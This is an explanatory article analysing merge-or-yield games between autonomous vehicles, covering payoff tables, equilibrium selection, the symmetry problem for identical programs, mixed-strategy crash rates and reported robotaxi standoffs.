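# Merging games between autonomous vehicles: two equilibria, no obvious choice, and the use of probability

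## What game do two vehicles play when they reach a merge together?

A merging game is a mathematical model of two vehicles that need the same stretch of road at the same moment. It comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, and engineers use it to write the software that controls how a self-driving car joins a lane. In the basic version, one car is on a ramp and must enter the main lane before the ramp ends. Another car is already in that lane, and both will reach the same gap at the same time. The ramp car can merge or hold back. The lane car can accelerate into the gap or slow down and leave it open.

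If exactly one car goes, both get through and one loses a little time. If both go, they collide. If both hold back, neither uses the gap, and they face the same problem a moment later with less ramp left. We can call this the merge-or-yield game, in which each car chooses Go or Yield. Researchers tend to call the vehicle whose software they are designing the "ego vehicle" and the other the "interacting vehicle". Here, the ramp car is the ego vehicle and the lane car is the interacting vehicle.

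*A merging–giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999), by the traffic researcher Hideyuki Kita, modelled merging as a game between two human drivers before there were driverless taxis. The driver on the ramp decides whether to merge, and the driver in the lane decides whether to give way.

A self-driving car makes its driving decisions in layers. A route planner picks the roads, the next layer chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the car ahead, changing lanes, or merging before or after a particular van, and a path planner works out the exact curve and speed. A controller then steers and brakes to follow them. The choice between Go and Yield belongs to the manoeuvre layer. Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2025), in *Quantum game models for interaction-aware decision-making in automated driving*, place their merging models at this layer, which they call the tactical level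 or manoeuvre planning. The game needs only two options per car because the path planner works out the details of the movement.

Most decision software, by their account, forecasts the other car's motion and plans around the forecast, as though the other driver would never react. This makes a car on a ramp too cautious. If the forecast has the lane car holding its speed and leaving no gap, the ramp car waits, even though the lane car might have slowed down once the ramp car began to move. In a game, each car's best choice instead depends on the other's.

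### The payoffs

In its standard form, a game is a triple (N, A, u). N is the set of players, here the ramp car and the lane car. Strictly, each player is a car's planning software together with the objectives its designers gave it, and "the car chooses" is shorthand for that. A is the set of action combinations. Each car can Go or Yield, so there are four combinations. For each combination, u gives each player a payoff, which is a number that is higher for outcomes the player ranks higher. The ramp car's payoff depends on the lane car's action as well as its own, and each car chooses without knowing the other's choice.

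Essalmi and colleagues give these payoffs for the merge. Call it the standard table; the ramp car's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lane car: Go (accelerate) | Lane car: Yield (slow down) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car: Go (merge)** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **Ramp car: Yield (hold back)** | 4, 10 | 1, 1 |

The pair 0, 0 represents a collision. The car that goes first gets 10, and the car that lets it pass gets 4 because it still arrives, but later. The pair 1, 1 represents a standoff in which both cars have slowed and neither has made progress, but without damage.

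These numbers have no unit, and Essalmi and colleagues chose them without measuring or deriving them. They list a payoff table that adapts to the traffic in real time as future work. In their companion table for a roundabout, a car that holds back receives 4 whether or not the other car goes. At the merge, it receives 4 if the other car goes but only 1 if both hold back. The difference makes some sense, since a ramp ends and a roundabout entry doesn't, but it is still the modeller's judgement.

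### Strategies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a choice of one action with certainty, such as merging. An action is a best response to the other player's action if no alternative gives a higher payoff against it. If the lane car accelerates, the ramp car gets 0 by merging and 4 by holding back, so its best response is Yield. If the lane car slows down, the ramp car gets 10 by merging and 1 by holding back, so its best response is Go. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the lane car. Because each car's best response is the opposite of the other's action, this is called an anti-coordination game. The best-known example is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

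A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The pair in which the ramp car goes and the lane car yields is an equilibrium, because the ramp car's payoff would fall from 10 to 1 if it switched to Yield, and the lane car's would fall from 4 to 0 if it switched to Go. The mirror image is also an equilibrium, so the table has two pure equilibria, one for each order of passage. The standoff, in which both cars yield, is not an equilibrium, because either car could raise its payoff from 1 to 10 by going while the other yielded, though they would crash if both went.

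A mixed strategy leaves the action to chance, with stated probabilities. Let p be the probability that the ramp car plays Go and q the probability that the lane car does. If the two draws are independent, the ramp car's expected payoff is its four payoffs weighted by how often each cell comes up:

0 × pq + 10 × p(1 − q) + 4 × (1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q)

A pure strategy is the special case in which p is 0 or 1. The definition of a Nash equilibrium is the same, but with expected payoffs in place of payoffs. Software can easily randomise by drawing a number and comparing it with p.

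The stipulated payoffs penalize a collision too little, scoring it only one point below a standoff. Suppose the ramp car's software puts the chance that the lane car will accelerate at one in five, so q = 0.2. The expected payoff is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 for Go and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 for Yield. A car that maximizes expected payoff would therefore merge at a one-in-five risk of a crash, and no company would put such a car on the road.

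*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores a crash very differently. It studies two cars in a narrow corridor, with payoffs of −1 for each step of delay, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. These payoffs are on a different scale from the merging table's, but putting −100 in place of each 0 in the standard table shows the effect of a large crash penalty. Go in the example above is then worth −20 + 8 = −12, so the ramp car should hold back. The two pure equilibria stay the same because they depend only on which of two numbers is larger. Results that involve probabilities change, so odds computed from the standard table shouldn't be carried over to a real ramp.

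### Standoffs between driverless cars

Human drivers rarely need any of this because, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, they wave each other ahead, study each other's faces, and signal an aggressive merge by driving along the edge of the lane marking. Two driverless cars have fewer cues, and cars from the same company may also run identical software. Qi and colleagues argue that such cars, when they meet in symmetric positions, will choose the same action and so cannot take the different roles a merge requires.

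Two reports describe cars from a single company blocking one another, one in Houston and one in a parking lot. As reported, neither incident meets the two conditions for a dispute over who goes first, which are that each car could proceed if the other were not in the way and that the road would clear if either one gave way.

The Houston jam happened in late September 2023 in the Montrose district, and the cars belonged to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. Several empty cars stopped at the corner of Montrose Boulevard and Hawthorne Street. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), police directed traffic around them, and a witness saw officers tap on a car's window to get it to move, without success. Qi and colleagues describe the setting as narrow intersections without signals, but this intersection had signals, and a storm had turned them all red, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Self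 driving cars in Houston stop, block intersection after thunderstorm*. Cruise told Axios that its cars "are designed to adhere to traffic signals", and told KHOU 11, the local station whose video Qi and colleagues cite, that they come to a complete stop in unusual situations. The cars all eventually got through on their own. Each had been waiting for a green light, so yielding to one another would not have helped.

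*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) recounts how, in the summer of 2024, residents of a San Francisco condominium heard empty cars honking at each other at all hours for two weeks in the Waymo parking lot next door. Waymo told CBS News that the cars honked when another vehicle reversed too close to them, a feature useful in city traffic, and that it had not expected this to happen so often in its own lots. It changed the software. InsideEVs also describes a queue of cars arriving at once, jamming the lot and seeming to block one another's way to the spaces. The honking therefore isn't evidence of how the cars settle who goes first, though the jam may have included a few small disputes of that kind.

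Other incidents that look like standoffs have other causes too:

- In Austin in 2023 almost two dozen Cruise cars gridlocked streets near the University of Texas after one of them got stuck in an intersection, as The Motor Report's *Autonomous cars cause gridlock in yet another US city* relates.
- During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymos halted at dead traffic lights, some of them in the middle of the intersection, according to Fortune (2025). A commentary at Stanford CIS, apparently on the same night, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others and suggests that requests for remote human help may have piled up faster than staff could handle them.
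- Earlier that month three Waymos sat frozen on a dead-end street in the same city, an event that ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) put in its headline as a "standoff". Waymo's statement, in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*, was that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third could not get past.
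- In November 2026 a Tesla Cybercab ended up stuck between two Waymos in Austin because one of the Waymos had turned into the wrong lane, as Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported.

The remaining, smaller group of encounters does resemble the game. They took place on narrow streets rather than ramps, and Waymo's cars now merge mainly on local roads and minor state highways because the company suspended freeway driving in November 2026. A narrow street still poses much the same choice, since one car drives through while the other waits or backs up, and either order works. The main difference is that two cautious cars that both choose Go will stop nose to nose instead of colliding, so the worst outcome in the table becomes another kind of standoff.

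California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video of two Waymos behind an Amazon van and a third that has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, with a fourth behind it. The van is in everyone's way, but the rest of the road is free, and the cars lack an order in which to use it. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a clip of two Waymos that meet head-on in a street with room for one, hesitate, and repeatedly try to edge past each other before they get clear. Viewers gave it the roughly accurate name "Waymo Chicken". It is the closest recorded case to two copies of the same software playing the merge-or-yield game, but the evidence is a short viral video, which cannot show what either car's planner was computing.

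Cars from different companies don't run identical software, but they can still clash if each settles on an order that the other has not accepted. In October 2026 somebody in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab stuck on a street with parked cars down both sides. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way case on film, after earlier "duels", and remarks that robotaxis trained to cope with erratic human drivers now have to cope with one another, whose behaviour is erratic in a different way. A post on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), gives the account of the person who filmed it. The Waymo kept creeping forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, going back and forth several times without breaking the deadlock. One car was going and the other yielding, as the table requires,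 but the street stayed blocked. With a third car in the road and no free kerb, a car that chooses Yield also needs somewhere to go, which a two-by-two table does not represent.

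## Why does neither pure equilibrium settle who goes first?

The standard table has two pure equilibria: ramp-first, where the lane car yields, and lane-first, where the ramp car yields. Either order would work, but both cars have to choose the same one.

The next table shows what each car would gain or lose in each of the four cells if it alone switched its action.

| Outcome | If the ramp car switches | If the lane car switches | Equilibrium? |
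|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 becomes 4 (gains 4) | 0 becomes 4 (gains 4) | No |
| Ramp-first | 10 becomes 1 (loses 9) | 4 becomes 0 (loses 4) | Yes |
| Lane-first | 4 becomes 0 (loses 4) | 10 becomes 1 (loses 9) | Yes |
| Both yield | 1 becomes 10 (gains 9) | 1 becomes 10 (gains 9) | No |

An equilibrium is a pair of actions, and each car controls only one of them. Suppose one company designs the ramp car's software for the equilibrium where the ramp car goes first, and another designs the lane car's software for the one where the lane car goes first. Each car follows its equilibrium correctly, so both go and they collide. If each company instead designs for the equilibrium where the other car goes first, both cars yield and the gap goes unused. In some games, players can safely combine actions from different equilibria, but here every such combination leads to a collision or an unused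 gap.

Qi and colleagues call an action rational if it leads to an acceptable outcome with at least one action by the other agent, and robust if it does so with every rational action by the other agent. In the merge, Go and Yield are both rational, since each is a car's action in one of the two equilibria. Neither is robust, because the merge fails if both cars go or both yield. Two cars can therefore fail to coordinate even if both aim to, and neither can prevent this alone.

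### The diagonal

Essalmi and colleagues write that because both equilibria lie on the diagonal of the table, standard techniques for selecting an equilibrium cannot resolve the game, and designers commonly use probability instead.

Read literally, this doesn't describe the table they print. The main diagonal runs from top left to bottom right, and it holds the collision and the standoff. The two equilibria are at the top right and bottom left, on what mathematicians call the anti-diagonal. Listing the lane car's actions in the opposite order moves them:

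| | Lane car: Yield | Lane car: Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car: Go** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ramp car: Yield** | 1, 1 | 4, 10 |

Both equilibria are now on the main diagonal, but the merge itself hasn't changed. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021), which sorts symmetric two-by-two games into types, treats two games as strategically equivalent if renaming the actions or the players turns one into the other. The position of the equilibria depends on the order of the columns, so it can't be the reason a car is unable to choose. The conclusion might still be right for a different reason, which the standard tests can check.

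### Running the selection tests

Neither car has a dominant action, meaning one that is better for it whatever the other car does, because each car's best response is the opposite of the other's action.

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two criteria for choosing among several equilibria. One is payoff dominance, which an equilibrium has if every player does better in it than in the alternatives. Ramp-first gives the ramp car 10 and the lane car 4, and lane-first reverses these payoffs, so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Comparing total payoffs or the waiting car's payoff doesn't help either, because the total is 14 and the waiting car gets 4 in both orders.

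Their other criterion, risk dominance, concerns how sure each car must be of the other before it should play its part in an equilibrium. In the ramp-first equilibrium, the ramp car goes and the lane car yields. If the lane car does yield, the ramp car is 9 better off going than yielding (10 against 1). If the lane car goes, the ramp car is 4 worse off going (0 against 4). So the ramp car should go if it puts the chance of the lane car yielding above 4/13, or about 31%. By yielding, the lane car gains 4 if the ramp car goes and loses 9 if the ramp car yields, so it should yield only if it puts the chance of the ramp car going above 9/13, or about 69%.

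In a two-by-two game with two pure equilibria like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose two required confidences add up to less than 1. Here they add up to exactly 1 for both ramp-first and lane-first. Comparing the products of the two cars' losses from switching always gives the same result. The product is 9 × 4 = 36 for ramp-first and 4 × 9 = 36 for lane-first, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

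A car could also play safe instead of looking for an equilibrium. Under the maximin rule, which some authors call a security strategy, it chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Going can give a payoff of 0, while yielding always gives at least 1, so both cars yield and reach a standoff. A realistic crash penalty strengthens the case for yielding. This result isn't stable, because a ramp car that expects the lane car to yield should go and get 10. If the lane car reasons the same way about the ramp car, both will go.

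Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, analyse a similar case with a self-driving car and a father and daughter at the kerb. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If both sides play safe, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The sensible outcome, in which the car slows a little and the family lets it pass, is neither a Nash equilibrium nor the result of playing safe. Lanzetti and colleagues recover it by having each side prepare for limited departures from the other's expected behaviour, rather than for the worst the other could do. This works because their car has a middle option, whereas each car in the merge-or-yield game can only go or yield.

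### Symmetry

Essalmi and colleagues are right, then, that these tests fail on their table. To see that the diagonal isn't responsible, compare a stag hunt, the standard example of a game about trust. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
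| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both lie on the main diagonal. Payoff dominance selects stag, because 4, 4 beats 3, 3 for both hunters. Risk dominance selects hare. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 9, and the larger product wins. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in such conflicts.

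Real players don't reliably follow either test. Böörs and colleagues describe an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which people played three versions of the stag hunt for 75 rounds. In the last five rounds, they chose the jointly better action 44%, 24% and 31% of the time. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, point out that orthodox game theory gives players no general reason to choose even the strategies that lead to the jointly best outcome. A selection criterion is an extra assumption, and designers who rely on one are assuming that the other car's designers adopted it too.

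The tests do fail on some games with equilibria on the diagonal. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, use the driving game, in which two drivers each keep left or keep right and get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good, so no test can choose between them. In practice, countries adopted one side or the other and stuck to it. The stag hunt has its equilibria in the same cells as the driving game, but the tests work on it.

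Swapping the ramp car and the lane car in the standard merge table leaves every payoff the same but turns the ramp-first equilibrium into the lane-first one. A rule that uses only the payoffs and ignores which car has which name therefore cannot favour either order. This applies to payoff dominance, risk dominance and every other rule of this kind. The only equilibrium that the swap leaves unchanged is the mixed one, in which both cars randomise with the same odds.

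A small asymmetry is enough to break the tie. Suppose the ramp is about to run out, so that waiting behind pays the ramp car 2 instead of 4, and leave every other payoff alone:

- In ramp-first, the ramp car still loses 9 by switching and the lane car still loses 4, so the product is 36.
- In lane-first, the ramp car now loses only 2 by switching (from 2 to 0) and the lane car still loses 9, so the product is 18.

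Ramp-first is now risk-dominant. Going is worthwhile for the ramp car as long as it puts the chance that the lane car will yield above 2/11, or about 18%. Payoff dominance still doesn't select either equilibrium, because the payoffs (10, 4) and (2, 10) favour different cars.

This helps only if both cars use the same payoffs. Suppose the ramp car's software assigns waiting a payoff of 2 for the ramp car and 4 for the lane car, while the lane car's software has these values reversed. Both cars apply the test correctly, but each computes that it should go first, and they crash. The cars could announce their payoffs by radio, but each would benefit from understating its payoff from waiting.

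*Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows this kind of incentive in a model of an intersection. Two connected cars each tell a roadside manager when they would like to cross. The manager serves the earlier report first and tosses a coin if the reports are equal, and a regulation requires each car to cross at exactly its allotted time. When the desired times are too close together for both cars to get them, honest reporting is generally not an equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, but there are often several, some better for one car and some for the other. They warn that if the cars choose their reports separately, those reports may not form an equilibrium. So two cars can face the same problem as in the four-cell table even when they have more actions to choose from and a manager to decide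 the order. The manager's rules also matter, and the paper proposes better ones.

### Chicken and Leader

People often describe a contested merge as a game of Chicken. The two games are similar, but they differ when both players yield. In Chicken, a player who yields prefers that the other yield too. In the merge, a car that yields does much better if the other car goes, because its payoff is 4 if it yields alone and 1 if both yield.

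Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, named the merge's payoff order. If games are distinguished only by the order of their payoffs, not the size, there are 78 different two-by-two games, and 12 of them are symmetric. Eight of the 12 are trivial because both players want the same outcome. For the other four, Rapoport started from the "natural" outcome, in which both players play safe, and asked what would tempt one of them to shift.

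The natural outcome of the merge is the standoff. If one car alone shifts to Go, its payoff rises from 1 to 10 and the other car's rises from 1 to 4. Rapoport called the player who shifts in such a game a "leader", because the shift helps both players but helps the one who shifts more. If both shift, both lose. In Chicken, the player who shifts gains at the other's expense and is called an "exploiter". A "hero" is a player whose shift helps both but helps the other more. The merge would become a Hero game if a crash were better than a standoff, because going would then be the safe choice, but no reasonable designer would score the outcomes that way.

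The next table compares the merge with the roundabout from Essalmi and colleagues and with an illustrative game of Chicken that changes only the payoff for mutual yielding. Each number is one car's payoff.

| Game | Goes while the other yields | Yields while the other goes | Both yield | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge (Leader) | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Roundabout (on the border) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
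| Chicken | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

All three games have the same two pure equilibria, and risk dominance ties in each. The roundabout falls exactly between the two types because a standoff there leaves a yielding car no worse off.

Böörs and colleagues measure how much of a game is a shared problem and how much is a contest by splitting every payoff into a common-interest part, the average of the two players' payoffs, and a conflict part, the remainder. The outcome 10, 4 splits into 7, 7 and +3, −3. In the merge, the common part is 7 for either order, 1 for a standoff and 0 for a crash, while the conflict over who goes first is worth 3 to each side. By this measure, having an order matters about twice as much as winning. They also state that neither equilibrium in Leader is Pareto optimal, meaning that some other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. This is a mistake, at least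 for a single encounter, because no outcome in the standard table improves on 10, 4 or 4, 10 in that way.

The distinction between Chicken and Leader matters most when the same players meet repeatedly. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, used a genetic algorithm, which copies, recombines and mutates strategies according to how well they score. The surviving strategies cooperated in the same way at the same time in repeated Chicken, but took turns in repeated Leader.

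In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues expect players to alternate when the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice what each player gets from the better of the two matching outcomes. The merge meets this condition, since 14 is far more than 2. The Chicken game above does not, since 14 is less than 16, so two players do better by both yielding every time than by taking turns. In their experiments, people chose between a freeway and a side road, a different game in which players also do better by alternating. Many pairs learned to take turns, but it could be slow. The pair they present as representative alternated steadily only after about 220 rounds.

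Two cars at a ramp will probably never meet again, so neither can offer to yield next time in exchange for going first now. A company that owns both cars doesn't need such a deal, because its total payoff is 14 whichever car goes first. It only needs one car to go and the other to yield, but its cars may be the least able to take opposite roles.

### Two copies of the same program

Suppose both cars run the same deterministic program f, so the same input always produces the same action. The program takes the car's own state (its position, speed and road ahead) first and the other car's state second. If the ramp car is in state x and the lane car is in state y, the ramp car plays f(x, y) and the lane car plays f(y, x).

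When the situation is perfectly symmetric (x = y), both cars compute f(x, x) and therefore either both go or both yield. The ramp-first and lane-first equilibria each require one car to go and the other to yield, so the cars can reach neither, however sophisticated f is.

Qi and colleagues prove this in a more general form. They define a swap operator that exchanges the two agents' states. A game is "homogeneous" if exchanging both the states and the actions exchanges the results, and two strategies are "identical" if each agent would do what the other would do in its place. In any state that the swap leaves unchanged, identical strategies must give equal actions. In their running example, two robots are in a middle zone with one charging bay on each side. Each robot can go left, go right or stay, and the robots succeed only if they pick different bays. Two robots with the same deterministic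 strategy must both go left, both go right or both stay, and none of these succeeds.

Giving the cars a memory doesn't solve the problem. If both yield and road conditions are the same for each, they are still in a symmetric situation a moment later, with matching memories. The program again receives equal inputs and returns equal actions, so both cars keep yielding until something outside the model intervenes. Identical programs would be an advantage in the driving game, where any arbitrary rule such as "keep right" makes two copies choose the same side, but in the merge a rule such as "go" makes them crash.

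How much this matters on a real ramp depends on what information the program uses. The ramp car and the lane car are in different states because only the ramp car's lane ends, so two copies of a program with the rule "yield if you are on the ramp" would settle the order immediately. The proof applies when the program decides from the symmetric standard table alone, or when the road gives no basis for telling the cars apart, as when two robotaxis meet head-on in a street with room for one.

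Qi and colleagues argue that exact symmetry isn't rare in practice, and sensor error can make nearly symmetric cars fail in the same way as exactly symmetric ones. For example, the rule might be that the car nearer the merge point goes first. If both cars are about 30 metres away and each car's sensors place it 20 centimetres closer than it is, each may conclude that it is nearer, and both go.

The proof assumes that the cars run identical, deterministic programs, that their situation is symmetric, and that neither sees the other's action before choosing its own. Qi and colleagues relax the last assumption by letting each agent respond to the other's behaviour as it unfolds. Designers who want one program for the whole fleet and a single simultaneous choice can instead give up determinism, because two copies of a program that draws random numbers can choose different actions.

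## What does one random choice achieve, and what does it cost?

Random draws let two copies of a program take opposite roles only if the draws are independent. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two cars with the same seed would draw the same number and make the same choice. Even with independent draws, the designer has to decide how often each car should go.

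### Even odds

The simplest rule is a coin toss, or uniform play, in which each car goes with probability one half. Essalmi and colleagues use it as one of their two classical rules for choosing by chance. The four outcomes in the standard table are then equally likely, so both cars go in 25% of encounters, exactly one goes in 50%, and both yield in 25%. Each car's expected payoff is (0 + 10 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.75.

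Uniform play isn't an equilibrium. If the lane car tosses a coin, the ramp car's expected payoff is 5 from going (half of 10) and 2.5 from yielding (half of 4 plus half of 1), so it should go every time. If it does, half of all encounters end in a crash and the lane car's expected payoff falls to 2.

In some games, it is an equilibrium for both players to toss a fair coin. Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009), in *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, describe two people who walk straight towards each other and, as in the driving game, must choose the same side to avoid a collision. If one tosses a coin, the other has an even chance of a collision on either side, so has no reason to prefer one. In the merge, a fair coin is not an equilibrium, because a vehicle facing a coin-tosser gets twice the payoff from going as from yielding.

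### Equilibrium odds

In equilibrium, neither car can gain by changing its own odds of going or yielding. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), explains that the expected payoff of any mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its pure actions. If Go had a higher expected payoff than Yield, a car could raise its average by always going, and if Yield had the higher one, by always yielding. So a car randomises in equilibrium only if Go and Yield have the same expected payoff.

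As before, let q be the probability that the lane car goes. The ramp car's two actions then pay:

- Go: 0 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 10q
- Yield: 4 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

The ramp car's expected payoffs from going and yielding are equal when 9 = 13q, so in equilibrium the lane car goes with probability q = 9/13, or about 69%. The table is symmetric, so the ramp car goes with the same probability. With these payoffs, both cars go and crash in (9/13)², or 47.9%, of encounters. Exactly one goes in 42.6%, so crashes are more common than merges, and both yield in the remaining 9.5%.

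When both cars randomise, each expects a payoff of 40/13, or about 3.08. In either pure equilibrium, even the car that waits gets more, with a payoff of 4.

Essalmi and colleagues use the same method for their other classical rule. Their formula for the lane car's odds has an error in the denominator, which uses the payoff for a standoff instead of the payoff for yielding to a car that goes. As printed, the formula gives 90% instead of 69%. Their formula for the ramp car's odds is correct.

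### The best odds two independent cars can share

Suppose a company owns both cars and can choose one probability p for its whole fleet. Exactly one car goes with probability 2p(1 − p), which pays the two cars 7 each on average, and both yield with probability (1 − p)², which pays 1 each. The expected payoff per car is therefore

14p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 12p − 13p²

This is largest at p = 6/13, or about 46%, where it equals 49/13, or 3.77.

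| Rule | Odds of Go | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Each car expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best common odds | 6/13 (46%) | 21.3% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 3.77 |
| Uniform play | 1/2 (50%) | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 3.75 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 9/13 (69%) | 47.9% | 42.6% | 9.5% | 3.08 |

Uniform play does nearly as well as the best common odds only because of the payoffs in this table, as a larger crash penalty will show. The best common odds aren't an equilibrium either. Against a car that goes 6/13 of the time, going has an expected payoff of 5.38 and yielding 2.38, so a rival company could gain by programming its cars to always go.

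The designers could make these odds an equilibrium by changing what the software maximises. Osborne sets an exercise in which drivers meet at an intersection and society teaches them to feel guilty about driving on. The guilt lowers their payoff from continuing, but they all end up better off because they continue less often. The same approach works at the merge if both cars' software deducts 3 points whenever the car goes. The expected payoff from Go is then 7 − 10q, while the payoff from Yield is still 1 + 3q, and the two are equal at q = 6/13. At those odds, going rather than yielding also lowers the other car's payoff by 3 points on average. The deduction exists only in the software, so each car's expected payoff in the standard table is 3.77. However, rival companies would have to adopt the same deduction, and randomising was supposed to make that sort of agreement unnecessary.

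### Costlier crashes

All of these results use the standard table's crash payoff of 0. If the crash payoff is −100 instead, the expected payoff is 10 − 110q for Go and still 1 + 3q for Yield, so the equilibrium probability of going falls to 9/113, or about 8%. For a crash payoff of −c, the probability is 9/(13 + c).

| Crash payoff | Odds of Go | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Each car expects |
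|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 47.9% | 42.6% | 9.5% | 3.08 |
| −100 | 8.0% | 0.6% | 14.7% | 84.7% | 1.24 |
| −1,000 | 0.9% | 0.008% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 1.03 |

A designer who sets a high penalty for crashes gets few crashes but also very few merges. As the penalty grows, each car's expected payoff approaches 1, the payoff from a guaranteed standoff.

Essalmi and colleagues attribute the frequent collisions under equilibrium probabilities to each car maximising its own payoff. The penalty for a crash is a better explanation, because the cars maximise their own payoffs in every row of this table, yet the collision rate falls from 48% to almost nothing.

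The low crash rates are less reassuring when compared with the number of merges. With a penalty of −100, there is one crash for every 23 encounters in which exactly one car goes. With −1,000, there is one for every 223. To get one crash per million such encounters, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 million points, and each car would then go about once in 500,000 encounters. With a single draw, making the crash rate low enough for a public road therefore means that both cars almost always yield.

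Uniform play ignores the crash penalty, so the cars crash in a quarter of encounters however large it is. With a crash payoff of −100, each car expects −21.25. If both cars use the same probability of going, the best one is 6/(13 + c), where c is the size of the penalty, so it falls as the penalty grows. It is always two thirds of the equilibrium probability. When c is 100, it is 5.3%, and each car expects 1.32.

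In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) found the same pattern at a zebra crossing. A cyclist can yield, dismount and walk, or ride across, and an approaching vehicle can go or stop. They set the collision payoffs between −200 and −500 and the ordinary outcomes between 1 and 20. In the mixed equilibrium with a human driver, the cyclist rides across with probability 14/221 (about 6%) and the driver goes with probability 7/261 (about 3%). Multiplying these gives a collision in roughly 0.17% of encounters. They stress that the exact odds depend on the payoffs they chose.

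They also varied the vehicle's speed. Collisions were less harmful at low speed, but they were more frequent because crossing was less risky. The estimated rate of fatal injuries was still much higher at high speed. Similarly, if better airbags changed the crash payoff in the merging game from −100 to −50, each car's equilibrium probability of going would rise from 8% to 14%, and crashes would more than triple, from 0.6% to 2.0% of encounters. Each crash would do half the harm, but the average loss from crashes would rise from 0.63 to 1.02 points per encounter.

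### Each car's odds depend on the other car's payoffs

The calculation above found the lane car's odds from the ramp car's payoffs, because in a mixed equilibrium each car's odds have to make the *other* car indifferent. A car's own payoffs determine its best response, but not its odds in this equilibrium.

When the ramp is about to run out, waiting gives the ramp car a payoff of 2 instead of 4. In the mixed equilibrium, the ramp car still goes 9/13 of the time (69%) because the lane car's payoffs haven't changed, although common sense suggests that it should go more often and risk dominance selected the order in which it goes first. The lane car now goes 9/11 of the time (82%), up from 69%. Yielding has become worse for the ramp car, so going must become worse too for their expected payoffs to stay equal, and that happens only if the lane car yields less often. The ramp car's expected payoff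 drops from 3.08 to 1.82, and both cars go in 57% of encounters.

Different crash penalties have an even stranger effect, because the car with the larger penalty goes more often. If the ramp car's software scores a crash at −100 and the lane car's scores it at 0, then in equilibrium the ramp car goes 69% of the time and the lane car 8%.

Osborne gives an example of this from outside traffic. An expert such as a mechanic may recommend a needless major repair, and the customer may reject the advice. If a new rule makes fraud less profitable, mechanics in the mixed equilibrium are no more honest than before. Customers accept the advice more often, which keeps fraud just as attractive as honesty.

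People don't reliably choose at equilibrium odds. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt report laboratory games that people played only once. Each game had one version in which behaviour matched the equilibrium prediction and another, with changed payoffs, in which it clearly did not. One of the games was matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. With symmetric payoffs, people's choices were close to the predicted even split. When the payoffs became very lopsided, players went for their own largest payoff instead of continuing to randomise. A self-driving car that expected human drivers to use equilibrium odds would therefore probably misjudge them when one driver has more at stake, such as a driver whose ramp is running out.

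### Nothing holds a car to its odds

When the lane car goes 9/13 of the time, the ramp car's expected payoff is 40/13 whether it goes, yields or mixes the two. Osborne states the general rule that in a game with two players and two actions each, mixing both actions is never a player's only best response. The ramp car's probabilities still matter to the lane car, because if the ramp car always goes, the lane car should always yield, and the mixed equilibrium no longer holds.

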